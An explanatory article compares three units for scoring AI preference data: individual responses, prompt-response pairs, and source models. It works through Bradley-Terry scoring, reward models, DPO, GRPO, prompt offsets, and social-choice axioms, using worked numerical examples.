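# Choosing the unit of comparison in preference data: responses, prompt-response pairs or source models

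## What is being compared in preference data

Preference data are records of which of two AI outputs someone preferred. Developers collect them to train language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, and evaluators collect them to rank finished models. The process is nearly the same in both cases. A person, or an AI system standing in for one, reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one. Analysts then turn thousands or millions of these picks into numerical scores, which requires them to decide what to score.

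The *unit of comparison* in preference data is what the analyst treats as winning or losing. An analyst can score each response against other responses to the same prompt (the text a user sends to the model), score each prompt and its response together as one item in a pool that spans every prompt in the data, or score the AI models that wrote the responses. The choice affects what a score means and how anyone can safely use it, but the records rarely determine which unit to use, because the same record usually fits all three.

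### One preference record

In a made-up record, the prompt is "What is 17 × 24?", model A answers "408" and model B answers "398". Annotator 12, who cannot see which model wrote which answer, marks "408" as better. The record holds a prompt, two responses, two *source models* (the AI models that generated the responses), an annotator and a label.

Arena, a website formerly called Chatbot Arena and LMArena, publishes real records of this kind. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the voting process. A visitor types any prompt, two anonymous models answer side by side, and the visitor votes before the site reveals the models' names. In LMArena's (2025) release of about 140,000 conversations, each row contains the two model names, the two conversations, the winner and a session identifier. The session identifier serves as an annotator field, on the assumption that one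 session generally means one user.

A vote for an answer means only that the voter found it better than the one beside it. Lambert, in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his online textbook on training with human feedback, points out that a model can still learn from a comparison in which every answer is wrong. Arena's voters can also choose "tie" or "both are bad", though a "both are bad" vote is hardly a comparison. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, take it to mean that neither answer reaches the voter's own threshold. Such votes averaged 17.1% of the 1.26 million they studied. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, a catalog page for the LMArena release, counts a tie as half a win and "both are bad" as zero, the same as a loss.

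The prompt field can also contain earlier model answers. On LMArena's newer interface, a visitor can continue the conversation after voting. The site then draws two new models and gives both the previous winning answer as context. About 30% of votes come from these later rounds, where the "prompt" includes text by models that may not be among the two being compared.

A field missing from a dataset can determine the unit of comparison. Arena's operators released a log of 1,799,991 votes in August 2024. Chen and colleagues report that it contains the model names, the vote and a scrambled voter identifier, but no prompt or answer text. Researchers can therefore use it to score models, but not to work out which texts people liked. Training data often include the text but no comparison between models. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*,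 define a training record as a prompt, two responses and a label, with both responses drawn from the one model that the developer wants to improve. One reason for using a single model is that, according to Lambert, developers generally assume that the best training data come from the model they are training or its close relatives.

### How votes become scores

Whichever unit they choose, most analysts rely on the Bradley-Terry model. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace it to Zermelo in 1929 and to Bradley and Terry in 1952, long before anyone applied it to chatbots. It gives each item i a score s(i) and assumes that

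P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(s(j) − s(i))).

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the gap between the two scores. With no gap, each item wins half the time. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scored item a 73% chance of winning, a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Only the gaps affect these chances, so adding 100 to every score would change none of them. Analysts therefore fix the zero point by convention. LMArena, for example, pins one older model, Mixtral 8x7B, at 1,114 and places the others relative to it. The letters i and j can stand for anything that wins and loses, such as tennis players, responses or chatbots.

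When the items are texts, developers usually train a *reward model*, which learns from preferences to score a response to a given prompt, rather than fitting a separate number for each item. In the usual construction, which Lambert describes in *Reward Modeling*, the developer takes a language model, adds a small output layer that produces a single number, and runs the model once on the prompt with the chosen response and once on the prompt with the rejected response. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the Bradley-Terry probability of the annotator's choice. If the reward model gives "408" a score of 2 and "398" a score of 1, the loss on the made-up record is −ln 0.73, or about 0.31. With the scores swapped, it would be 1.31. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the average loss, and the finished reward model can then score responses that no annotator has read.

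Those scores are then used to train a *policy*, the standard term for a language model seen as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt. Under the objective in Lambert's *Lecture 2*, training raises the average reward of the policy's responses, minus a penalty that grows as the policy's probabilities move away from those of a reference model. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A leaderboard doesn't require training a policy, since its product is the list of scores.

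A 73% chance of winning also means different things for different units. Sun and colleagues derive the formula for responses by assuming that each response has a fixed value, that each annotator adds a personal bias to it, and that the difference between the biases on the two responses follows a logistic distribution. The only randomness is then in which annotator is drawn, so 73% is the share of annotators who would pick the first answer. For source models, each new comparison uses a new prompt, newly written answers and usually a new voter, so 73% is the share of wins across all of these.

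### Three codings of the same record

The record about 17 × 24 can be coded for analysis in three ways. Coding by response records that "408" beat "398" among answers to "What is 17 × 24?". Coding by prompt-response pair records that the item ("What is 17 × 24?", "408") beat the item ("What is 17 × 24?", "398"). Coding by source model records only that model A beat model B, which omits the prompt and the text of the responses. The other two codings omit which model wrote each response.

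LMArena's 2025 release shows how far the bookkeeping changes. The Stanford AIMS Lab counts 128,287 items and 53 models in it, and notes that prompts almost never recur from one model pair to another. If each item is one comparison between two responses, the totals come out roughly like this:

| Unit of comparison | What gets a score | Number of scores | Comparisons per scored item |
|---|---|---|---|
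| Response | Each response, on a scale that belongs to its prompt | 257,000, on 128,000 separate scales | 1 |
| Prompt-response pair | Each prompt together with its response, on one scale for all prompts | 257,000, on a single scale | 1 |
| Source model | Each model | 53 | 4,800 on average |

Using responses or prompt-response pairs as the unit gives the same totals but a different number of scales. With one scale for all prompts, an analyst can subtract the score of a poem from the score of an answer to an arithmetic problem, and the difference is meant to be meaningful even though no voter compared the two. What the votes determine about that difference depends on further assumptions.

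Data collectors usually compare each response only once, but they don't have to. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on preferences, was trained with several comparisons for each prompt, as Lambert notes. If an annotator ranks four responses to a prompt, the ranking yields six comparisons, and each response takes part in three. Each response is still compared only with other responses to the same prompt.

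Sun and colleagues make the number of comparisons per item central to their account. By their count, Arena has 130 models and 1.7 million comparisons, an average of more than 26,000 per model. A typical reward-modeling dataset with N prompt-response pairs has N/2 comparisons, because each pair is compared only once. They compare both figures with a theoretical result that estimating N separate scores from random pairings takes at least on the order of N log N comparisons. That is around 600 for 130 models, and Arena has more than two thousand times as many. For the 257,000 pairs in the LMArena release, it is around 3.2 million, about 25 times the number of votes in the release. These are rough magnitudes because the result leaves a constant factor open, but no plausible constant would close a gap that large between the two cases.

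Collecting more data increases the number of comparisons per model much more than the number per prompt-response pair. Chiang and colleagues had about 240,000 votes on some 50 models in January 2024. By November 22, 2026, Arena (2026) listed 9,241,799 votes on 427 models, or about 43,000 comparisons per model. New votes go to the same few hundred models, but a new training record usually adds two new prompt-response pairs, so the ratio stays at one comparison for every two pairs however much data a developer buys.

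Reward models get around the shortage by using one function to score every prompt-response pair, including pairs that appear in no comparison, instead of estimating N separate numbers. The function's input is an embedding, a list of numbers that summarizes the prompt and response. Sun and colleagues compare this to a sports analyst rating a team that has played little, using features such as the team's composition or funding. A list of 53 model scores includes no such features, so a model that joins the leaderboard has no score until people vote on its answers.

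### What counts as an alternative

Researchers have also asked directly what is being compared, mostly using terms from social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. Social choice theorists call the options people choose among *alternatives*. In an election, the alternatives are obviously the candidates.

Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, find it harder to identify the alternatives for AI. The alternatives could be all possible settings of a network's parameters, so that each is a complete model, but they dismiss this option as conceptually intractable. The alternatives could instead be a small, explicit set of responses to a prompt, which is what most RLHF uses. Or they could be all possible responses to the prompt, in which case an evaluator can state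 a preference by writing the answer they would like best. Conitzer and colleagues grant that this last option does not address how to generalize beyond a single prompt.

Another option is to compare probability distributions over responses. Language models respond with some randomness anyway, and on a controversial question it may be fairer to vary the answer, since any single answer will leave out considerations on one side. But people may struggle to compare two distributions. A compromise is to select a small set of answers, which a system could then merge into one response that lists them.

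Conitzer and colleagues remark that the things a rule chooses need not be of the same type as the things people judged, and this applies to nearly all preference data. Arena's voters compare two texts, but the leaderboard ranks models. RLHF annotators also compare two texts, but the result is a policy, which is a distribution over responses for every prompt. Arena's ranking is also closer than it might seem to the option they call intractable, because each fixed open-weight model on the list is one setting of a network's parameters. The ranking is workable because it covers a few hundred existing models and nobody has to inspect their parameters.

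In *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, written at about the same time, Dai and Fleisig (2024) treat prompt-response pairs as the alternatives, an option missing from that list, because the goal is a reward function that can score any such pair. Fang and colleagues, who come from statistics, do not need to choose a single unit. Their review treats reward modeling as a Bradley-Terry model in which the score is a function of the prompt-response pair, and then turns to the ranking of language models as an application "with a different choice of objects."

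### Two models and two kinds of prompt

Suppose now that models A and B answer many prompts of two kinds: arithmetic questions like the one about 17 × 24, and requests for short poems. Both models answer every prompt, a different annotator judges each pair of answers, and nobody votes for a tie. The votes divide as follows:

| Kind of prompt | Votes for A | Votes for B |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 90% | 10% |
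| Poems | 40% | 60% |

Every vote here is a *within-prompt comparison*, a judgment between two responses to the same prompt, so no annotator compares an answer to an arithmetic prompt with a poem. The *prompt mix*, the proportion of each of the two kinds of prompt in the data, can take any value.

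## The case for comparing responses to one prompt

A chatbot trained on the votes in the example above chooses among possible answers when a user asks for 17 × 24, and among possible poems when a user asks for a poem. It never has to compare "408" with a poem, and neither did the annotators, who saw two answers to one prompt. People who take the response as the unit of comparison think analysts should read the data in the same way, so they see no need to decide whether a good answer to one prompt is better than a good answer to another.

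Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) make this case most firmly in *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization*, writing that "direct comparison of responses stemming from different prompts should be avoided." Their argument is mathematical and applies to a wide range of training methods, provided each conversation ends after one model response.

### Each prompt as its own election

Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, describe the view in terms of social choice theory. Each prompt is a separate election with its own alternatives, which are all possible responses to that prompt up to some maximum length. The voters are the people whose preferences appear in the data. The policy gives each response a probability, so it is a lottery over the alternatives.

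They propose that the policy should approximate a *maximal lottery*. For two responses a and b, let M(a, b) be the number of people who prefer a minus the number who prefer b. A lottery π is maximal if, for every other lottery π′,

Σ π(a) M(a, b) π′(b) ≥ 0, summed over all a and b.

If one response is drawn from this lottery and one from any rival lottery, the average margin never favors the rival. A response that beats every other by majority vote, called a Condorcet winner, gets all the probability. If the majorities form a cycle, the lottery spreads its probability over several responses.

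Their main example has a single prompt, which asks for a favorite color. Two people rank red first, then green, then blue. Three people rank blue first, then red, then green. Blue beats each of the other colors by three votes to two, so the maximal lottery always answers "blue". Standard reward learning favors red. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that, with unlimited comparisons and complete freedom in setting scores, a Bradley-Terry fit ranks responses by their Borda scores. A response's Borda score is its chance of beating a randomly drawn candidate for the same prompt. Across the five voters, red wins 7 of its 10 pairings, blue 6 and green 2. At the best fit, each response's predicted average win rate equals its actual one, and a higher fitted score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the fitted scores put responses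 in the same order as their Borda scores.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested this by training copies of a small language model, Gemma 2 2B, on 2,048 simulated votes. The RLHF policy put nearly all its probability on red, and a policy trained to approximate the maximal lottery put nearly all of it on blue. When they removed green, which nobody ranked first, the RLHF policy switched to blue. When the preferences were circular, the lottery policy gave each color about a third of the probability, while the RLHF policy settled on one arbitrarily.

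Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, set up the election in the same way but reach a more favorable conclusion about RLHF. They assume that at most one annotator labels each pair, as is usual in practice, and show that the reward model then gives its highest score to the Condorcet winner if there is one. The two results are compatible because the color experiment had about 680 votes on each of its three pairs, enough to show how narrow blue's majorities were, whereas a single label shows only a win or a loss. However, using a single label means treating one person's choice as the majority's, so the Condorcet winner in the data may not be the response most people would choose.

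Even with a fixed prompt, someone must also decide which responses count as separate candidates. In *RLHF and IIA*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024) use the prompt "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?", to which GPT-3.5 tends to give a short answer and GPT-4 a more informative one. If annotators choose from one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers, the reward model can score the GPT-3.5 style higher even though a large majority prefer the GPT-4 style, because the three similar answers split the vote. If 70% of annotators like the GPT-4 style and pick among its three answers at random, each of those gets about 23% of the votes, against 30% for the GPT-3.5 answer. Xu and colleagues find that the problem is smaller when annotators see two answers at a time. However, Halpern and colleagues warn that language models naturally produce many near-copies of the same answer, and that the number of copies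 can still shift the scores.

### A response still needs its prompt

Much of this work leaves the prompt out of its notation. Xu and colleagues explain that including it "would only complicate the discussion", and Conitzer and colleagues also write the reward model as a function of the output alone. This shorthand is harmless while the prompt stays fixed. Taken literally, it means that a text gets the same score whatever the prompt, which makes it a different and much worse unit of comparison.

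"Yes" correctly answers "Is 17 prime?" but not "Is 18 prime?" Suppose annotators compare "yes" with "no" equally often under the two prompts and always choose correctly. Each string then wins half its comparisons, so a model that scores strings without their prompts fits the data best by scoring both equally, which gives each a 50% chance of winning any comparison. If three-quarters of the prompts called for "yes", the best fit would score "yes" higher by ln 3, or about 1.1, under every prompt, including those where it is wrong.

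A reward model that reads the prompt can rank "yes" first for a prompt about 17 and last for one about 18. This lets the order of the responses differ from prompt to prompt, which is all this view requires, without putting the two prompts on a common scale.

### Why prompt offsets cancel

A *prompt offset* is a number f(x) added to the rewards of all responses to prompt x. It doesn't change their order or the gaps between them, so votes between those responses carry no information about it. The main argument for comparing responses to the same prompt is that the best policy doesn't depend on the offset either.

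For one prompt x, RLHF looks for the policy π that maximizes

Σ π(y|x) r(x, y) − β Σ π(y|x) ln[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)], summed over all responses y.

The first sum is the average reward. The second, called the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model π_ref, and β sets the size of the penalty. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give a short derivation of the optimum. Define

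π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where the normalizer Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) over all responses, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β ln[π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β ln Z(x).

Substituting this into the objective gives β ln Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence of π from π*. The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the optimal policy.

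Adding f(x) to every reward for the prompt multiplies both Z(x) and each numerator in π* by exp(f(x)/β), so the factor cancels. If β = 1 and the reference model assigns equal probability to "408" and "398", the optimal policy answers "408" 73% of the time, whether their respective rewards are 2 and 1 or 102 and 101.

A second argument covers networks too limited to reach π*. An offset adds the average of f(x) over all prompts to the objective, and this amount is the same for every policy because the policy doesn't affect which prompts users send. The ranking of policies therefore stays the same, even if the network has to share its weights across prompts. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) contains the same result for an objective that rewards randomness in the policy instead of using a KL penalty.

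Each prompt can have its own zero point, but differences in reward need a common scale across prompts because their size matters. Doubling the rewards for the arithmetic prompt to 4 and 2 would raise the share of "408" from 73% to 88%. And if one network has to trade off performance on two equally common prompts, a gap of 2 on one counts for more than a gap of 1 on the other.

Wu and colleagues' advice also goes further than the proof supports. The proof shows that this kind of training doesn't need comparisons between prompts, but not that people are unable to make such comparisons or that the comparisons are useless for other purposes.

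### The same cancellation in other methods

*Direct preference optimization* (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It relies on the equation above that expresses the reward in terms of the optimal policy. In the Bradley-Terry model, only the difference between two rewards matters, and for two responses to one prompt that difference is

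β ln[π*(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₁|x)] − β ln[π*(y₂|x) / π_ref(y₂|x)].

The term β ln Z(x) appears in both rewards and cancels, along with any offset. This makes DPO practical, since computing Z(x) would mean summing over every possible response. For responses to two different prompts, β ln Z(x₁) − β ln Z(x₂) would remain. *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment* (2024) explains that the normalizer also does not cancel when annotators rate single responses instead of pairs, so the training method has to learn it.

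DPO gives every prompt-response pair a number, β ln[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)], but these numbers don't establish a common scale across prompts, because the zero point for each prompt comes from the requirement that probabilities add up to 1. Rafailov and colleagues prove that exactly one reward function has this form in each family of functions that differ only by an offset for each prompt. DPO picks that function by construction, without any evidence about how the prompts compare.

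*Best-of-n* selection requires no training. The system samples n responses to a prompt and returns the one with the highest reward. In Rafailov and colleagues' tests, the benefit leveled off at about 64 to 128 samples per prompt. Adding the same number to all n rewards can't change which is highest. But if a developer instead keeps the highest-scored responses from a pool that spans many prompts, an offset added to every reward for one prompt can determine whether that prompt is represented.

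*Group relative policy optimization* (GRPO) removes offsets by subtraction. *OR Else* (2026) credits the method to the DeepSeekMath project and notes its later use in training DeepSeek-R1, and *APR* (2026) calls it the mainstream method. The policy writes a group of responses to one prompt, and each response gets an *advantage*, a number that tells the training algorithm whether to make the response more or less likely. In the form that *DAPO* (2025) gives, the advantage is

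(reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Rewards of 2, 1, 1 and 0 have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.71, so the advantages are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Adding 100 to all four rewards raises the mean by 100 and leaves the advantages unchanged. Dividing by the standard deviation also cancels any positive factor that multiplies all the rewards for a prompt. Such a factor can't change the winner in best-of-n either, but it does change π*, as the doubled rewards for the arithmetic prompt showed. If every response to a prompt earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt, however high or low the reward. DAPO's variant of GRPO therefore keeps sampling until every prompt in its batch has both right and wrong answers.

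### Offsets and noisy training

An offset that doesn't change the best policy can still make it harder to find. The basic *policy gradient* method samples a response and moves the model's weights along the gradient of the response's log probability, multiplied by its reward. An offset adds f(x) times the average of that gradient to the expected update. This average is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1, so the offset changes the variance of the update but not its expected value.

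Suppose a single parameter controls the choice between "408" and "398", which are currently equally likely. The gradient of the log probability is +½ for "408" and −½ for "398". With rewards of 2 and 1, a sampled update is either 1 or −0.5, with an average of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.75. With rewards of 102 and 101, it is either 51 or −50.5. The average is still 0.25, but the standard deviation is 50.75. It takes 9 samples in the first case and about 41,000 in the second to reduce the standard error to the size of the average update. Subtracting the mean reward before each update removes all the noise in this example.

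Proximal policy optimization (PPO), for years the default algorithm for RLHF, subtracts an estimate made by a second network, the value function, which has to learn the offsets too. Wu and colleagues prove that two reward functions that differ only by offsets can lead PPO to different updates from the same starting point. Their alternative, P3O, samples two responses to each prompt and uses only the difference between their rewards. With GPT-4 as the judge, P3O's responses beat PPO's 57.0% of the time on a standard set of dialogue prompts. That result doesn't isolate the effect of offsets, because P3O also has no value function and updates on whole responses instead of token by token.

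### When one reply affects the next prompt

The proof assumed that the policy does not influence which prompts it receives. In a conversation it does, because the user's second message depends on the model's first reply. An offset on a later prompt can then change which first reply is best.

Suppose a user makes a vague request. The model can answer at once or ask what the user means, and each choice leads to a different second message from the user. The total reward is the sum of the rewards for the two turns, with no penalty for diverging from the reference model. The last column shows the results when 2 is added to the reward for every second-turn reply that follows an immediate answer.

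| First reply | Reward for first reply | Best reward on second turn | Total | Total with offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Ask a question | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The offset changes the best policy from asking a question to answering immediately, even though it doesn't change the order of any two replies to the same message.

A KL penalty softens the switch but doesn't prevent it. Suppose β = 1, the reference model is equally likely to give either first reply, and on the second turn it is equally likely to give the best reply or one that scores 1 less. The optimal policy then asks a question 73% of the time without the offset and 27% of the time with it. The term β ln Z(x), which canceled in the single-turn case, now measures the value of reaching prompt x, and an offset of f(x) raises that value by exactly f(x).

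This agrees with a theorem that Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 about *potential-based shaping*, a way to change rewards without changing the best policy. The method assigns a number Φ to each state, here the conversation so far, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where γ is the discount on future rewards. In the example, γ is 1, and Φ is zero at the start and the end. To add 2 to the second turn after an immediate answer, Φ must be −2 at that point, which also subtracts 2 from the reward for answering immediately. The total returns to 2, so asking a question is best again. A prompt offset can't make this deduction, because the deduction applies to only one of the two replies to the opening request.

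The theorem identifies the changes that are safe under any rules for moving between states. Other changes may be safe in a particular conversation, and *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) characterizes all those that preserve the optimal policies under given rules. An offset of 0.5 in the example would leave asking a question ahead, by 3 to 2.5, though under the KL penalty its share would still fall from 73% to 62%. An equal offset on every turn is harmless if all conversations have the same length, but otherwise it rewards longer ones. Differences in length also cause a problem for DPO because, according to *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents* (2024), the normalizers don't cancel directly when the two conversations in a pair have different lengths.

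Halpern and colleagues allow a prompt to include the dialogue so far, which is convenient for scoring single replies. But a reward model trained on such comparisons can have a different arbitrary offset for each history, and adding its scores across turns adds those offsets too. Optimizing each turn separately avoids this problem but ignores how a reply affects later turns. In the example, a policy trained that way would answer immediately, because 1 is more than 0.

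GRPO has a related problem. *RTPO* (2026) points out that several attempts at one request can be in different states a few turns later, so a group average mixes results from different situations. The resulting error can be at least as large as the real advantage of a good reply. Grouping attempts that are in the same state at that turn removes the error.

Another solution is to treat the whole conversation as the response. *DRIFT* (2026) derives the optimal policy over complete conversations that start from the same prompt, each with a single reward. An offset on the opening prompt then cancels as before, but whoever supplies the reward has to judge entire conversations instead of single replies.

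## The case for comparing prompt-response pairs

A reward model trained on votes about arithmetic and votes about poems is a single function that scores responses to both. Dai and Fleisig therefore treat prompt-response pairs as the alternatives, so the pair ("What is 17 × 24?", "408") is a candidate in the same election as pairs that contain poems. They acknowledge that annotators compare responses to the same prompt, but the aim of collecting the votes is "a global reward function that can score any prompt-response pair."

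This election is unusual because the number of candidates is unlimited, each voter sees very few of them, and most get no votes. It also has to produce a score for every candidate rather than a winner, and the test is how well it scores the candidates that nobody voted on.

The aim requires a function that accepts any pair as input, but such a function doesn't necessarily make scores under different prompts comparable. A school can rank every pupil within their class, which is also one function defined for everybody, but third place in one class and fifth in another don't determine which pupil is better. Dai and Fleisig therefore need another premise. They explicitly assume that all alternatives are *commensurable*, meaning that "there is a reasonable and well-defined comparison across alternatives."

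It isn't obvious how to compare responses to different prompts. An annotator choosing between "408", the correct answer to one prompt, and a fairly good poem written for another might ask how close each comes to the best possible response, and choose "408" because it is fully correct. Or the annotator might ask which user gained more, and choose the poem. Either question could be used to rank all prompt-response pairs, but the two rankings would differ.

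In *Reviving The Classics*, Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) consider the assumption most plausible when two prompts differ by, for example, one word but have the same meaning. The same responses will probably be helpful or harmful for both prompts, so pairs from the two are easy to compare. But they concede that the reward function may be "very rough" between prompts, in which case what a model learns about one prompt doesn't carry over to another.

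### Axioms for responses without votes

Social choice theorists often judge voting rules by axioms, which are properties that any reasonable rule should have. Dai and Fleisig restate several of these axioms for functions that score prompt-response pairs. They describe each pair by a list of features a, and each voter by a list of weights θ. The voter's reward for the pair, written ⟨θ, a⟩, is the sum of each feature multiplied by its weight. The function f gives each pair a score for the whole population of voters.

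Unanimity normally means that if every voter prefers a to b, the rule ranks a above b. Dai and Fleisig add a margin ε, since very small preferences may not matter:

if ⟨θ, a⟩ − ⟨θ, b⟩ > ε for every voter, then f(a) − f(b) > ε.

Condorcet consistency normally means that a candidate who beats every other by majority vote must win. The new version is

if the average of ⟨θ, a⟩ − ⟨θ, b⟩ over all voters is above ε, then f(a) − f(b) > ε.

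This replaces the majority with an average, which can reverse the result. If two voters prefer a by 1 and a third prefers b by 5, the majority favors a, but the average gap is 1 in favor of b. The restated axiom therefore relies on comparing the strength of preferences between people as well as between prompts.

The average of all voters' rewards always satisfies both axioms. If every voter's gap is above ε, the average gap is too. But a developer can't calculate this average from votes, because a vote records only which response someone preferred, not by how much. Because a and b can have different prompts, the axioms also constrain comparisons that ordinary votes don't cover. If every voter would rate "408" above a certain poem by more than ε, f has to do the same, even though nobody voted on the two.

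### How a shared function can overrule everyone

In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) also treat prompt-response pairs as candidates and score them all with one linear function of their features. They prove that the usual Bradley-Terry fit, like fits with many similar loss functions, can then violate unanimity in its original sense. The Bradley-Terry fit respects unanimity when each candidate can be scored independently.

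For example, suppose that the only features of a response are its number of jokes and whether it is correct. Three-quarters of voters give a joke a weight of 1 and correctness a weight of 3. The rest give a joke a weight of −2 and correctness a weight of 1. The developer collects 100 votes, split 75 to 25, on each pair of answers to the first prompt, and 5 votes on the second prompt.

| Response | Jokes | Correct | Reward, larger group | Reward, smaller group | Fitted score |
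|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1, answer A | 2 | Yes | 5 | −3 | 1.47 |
| Prompt 1, answer B | 1 | Yes | 4 | −1 | 0.92 |
| Prompt 1, answer C | 0 | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Prompt 2, answer D | 0 | Yes | 3 | 1 | 0.37 |
| Prompt 2, answer E | 1 | No | 1 | −2 | 0.55 |

All 5 voters on the second prompt choose D, as would everyone else, but the fitted function scores E higher. The votes on the first prompt dominate the fit, and the best fit to those votes alone gives jokes a weight of 0.76 and correctness a weight of zero. The 5 votes on the second prompt are too few to correct this. An analyst who treated each prompt as a separate election would rank D first.

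The example depends on the second prompt having few votes, but Ge and colleagues' theorem holds even if every voter ranks every candidate. The theorem does depend on the function being linear in fixed features. A more flexible reward model could weight jokes differently under the two prompts and avoid the mistake.

### Order consistency

Sun and colleagues also arrive at prompt-response pairs, but through a statistical argument. They define the reward as a function r of an embedding Ψ(x, y) of prompt x and response y. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two such rewards, so the two prompts don't have to be the same. Sun and colleagues therefore regard the usual restriction to one prompt as a habit, and describe their own proposal as a "why not" observation. They also prove that, if the true reward is smooth enough and the comparisons aren't too lopsided, the error in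 a neural network's predicted preference probabilities shrinks to zero as the training data grows. However, that error is an average over the kinds of comparison in the data, so training only on within-prompt comparisons doesn't guarantee accurate predictions for cross-prompt ones.

They then argue that a reward model needs only to put pairs in the right order. A learned reward r̂ has *order consistency* with the true reward r if, for any two distinct prompt-response pairs,

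[r̂(x₁, y₁) − r̂(x₂, y₂)] × [r(x₁, y₁) − r(x₂, y₂)] > 0.

Equivalently, r̂ is a strictly increasing function of r. This is enough for best-of-n selection, but not for recovering the best policy under a KL penalty, because that policy also depends on the sizes of the differences in reward.

For best-of-n, the condition is also stronger than necessary. Suppose the arithmetic answers "408" and "398" have true rewards of 2 and 1 and learned rewards of 5 and 4, while two poems have true rewards of 4 and 3 and learned rewards of 1 and 0. The learned rewards get both within-prompt orders right and all four cross-prompt orders wrong, but best-of-n still returns the better response to each prompt. The cross-prompt mistakes matter in *pooled selection*, where a developer keeps the highest-scored responses from a collection that spans many prompts. Keeping the top two by learned reward would select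 both arithmetic answers, including the wrong one, instead of the poems, which have the highest true rewards.

Nobody can observe true rewards, so Sun and colleagues measure how often the reward model matches annotators' labels. They assume that an annotator picks the pair with the higher true reward with probability ξ(Δ), where Δ is the size of the reward gap. This probability is at least one half and rises with the gap. They prove that if a model matches the labels often enough, it will also mostly match the true order.

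But "often enough" in the theorem means more than 85% of the time, and no model can agree with new labels more often than those labels are correct on average. The guarantee therefore applies only if annotators are right more than 85% of the time, which gives developers a reason to look for comparisons that annotators find easier.

### Larger gaps and more correct labels

Sun and colleagues argue that cross-prompt comparisons are easier, because responses to different prompts tend to differ more in reward. Their main example sets the annotator's accuracy at

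ξ(Δ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−βΔ)),

where β measures skill. An annotator with β = 0 guesses, and a very large β means almost no mistakes. The rewards of responses to prompt x follow a Gaussian distribution with mean μ(x) and variance σ².

If rewards for responses to a given prompt have variance σ² around that prompt's mean, the mean cancels in a within-prompt comparison and the difference in reward has variance 2σ². In a cross-prompt comparison, if the means vary between prompts with variance τ², the difference has variance 2σ² + 2τ². Cross-prompt gaps are therefore larger on average, and annotators make fewer mistakes.

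| Variance of β times the difference in reward | Labels that are correct |
|---|---|
| 1 | 67.5% |
| 2 | 72.5% |
| 4 | 77.8% |
| 10 | 84.3% |

If the average reward varies between prompts as much as rewards vary within one prompt (τ² = σ²), moving to cross-prompt comparisons doubles the variance of the difference between two rewards. An annotator who was right 67.5% of the time would then be right 72.5% of the time. Sun and colleagues list these percentages beside values of β²σ², where σ² is the variance of a single response's reward. In their own derivation, however, the difference between two responses' rewards has twice that variance, and the percentages match the variance of the difference. With β²σ² = 1, the correct figures are therefore 72.5% within prompts and 77.8% across them, which is still an improvement of about five percentage points.

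Their theorem extends the result beyond this example. Under the theorem, cross-prompt labels are at least as accurate on average as same-prompt labels whenever ξ is increasing and concave (each further increase in the gap helps less) and the reward distributions for all prompts have the same symmetric, single-peaked shape, though their centers and widths may differ. Moving the centers apart makes small gaps rarer, which raises accuracy. Differences in width also can't lower it on average, but the proof of this treats the difference between two rewards as a rescaled copy of one reward, which is correct for Gaussian rewards but not for every distribution the theorem covers. The conference version, *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025), keeps order consistency but leaves the Gaussian example and the theorem out of the main text.

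### Whether equal gaps are equally easy to judge

The theorem assumes that an annotator's accuracy depends only on the gap in reward. Judging "408" against a poem would then be no harder than judging it against "398", provided the gap was the same. The experiments with cross-prompt labels can't test this assumption, because the simulated annotator was a reward model whose errors depended only on the gap.

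Economists who study choice have reasons to doubt the assumption. *Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) analyzes models in which the probability of choosing an option depends on the difference in value divided by a distance between the two options. *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) uses a similar ratio, in which the distance measures how much the options' features differ. When the difference in value is the same, people find options with very different features harder to compare because they have to weigh more trade-offs. An answer to an arithmetic question has much less in common with a poem than with another answer to the same question.

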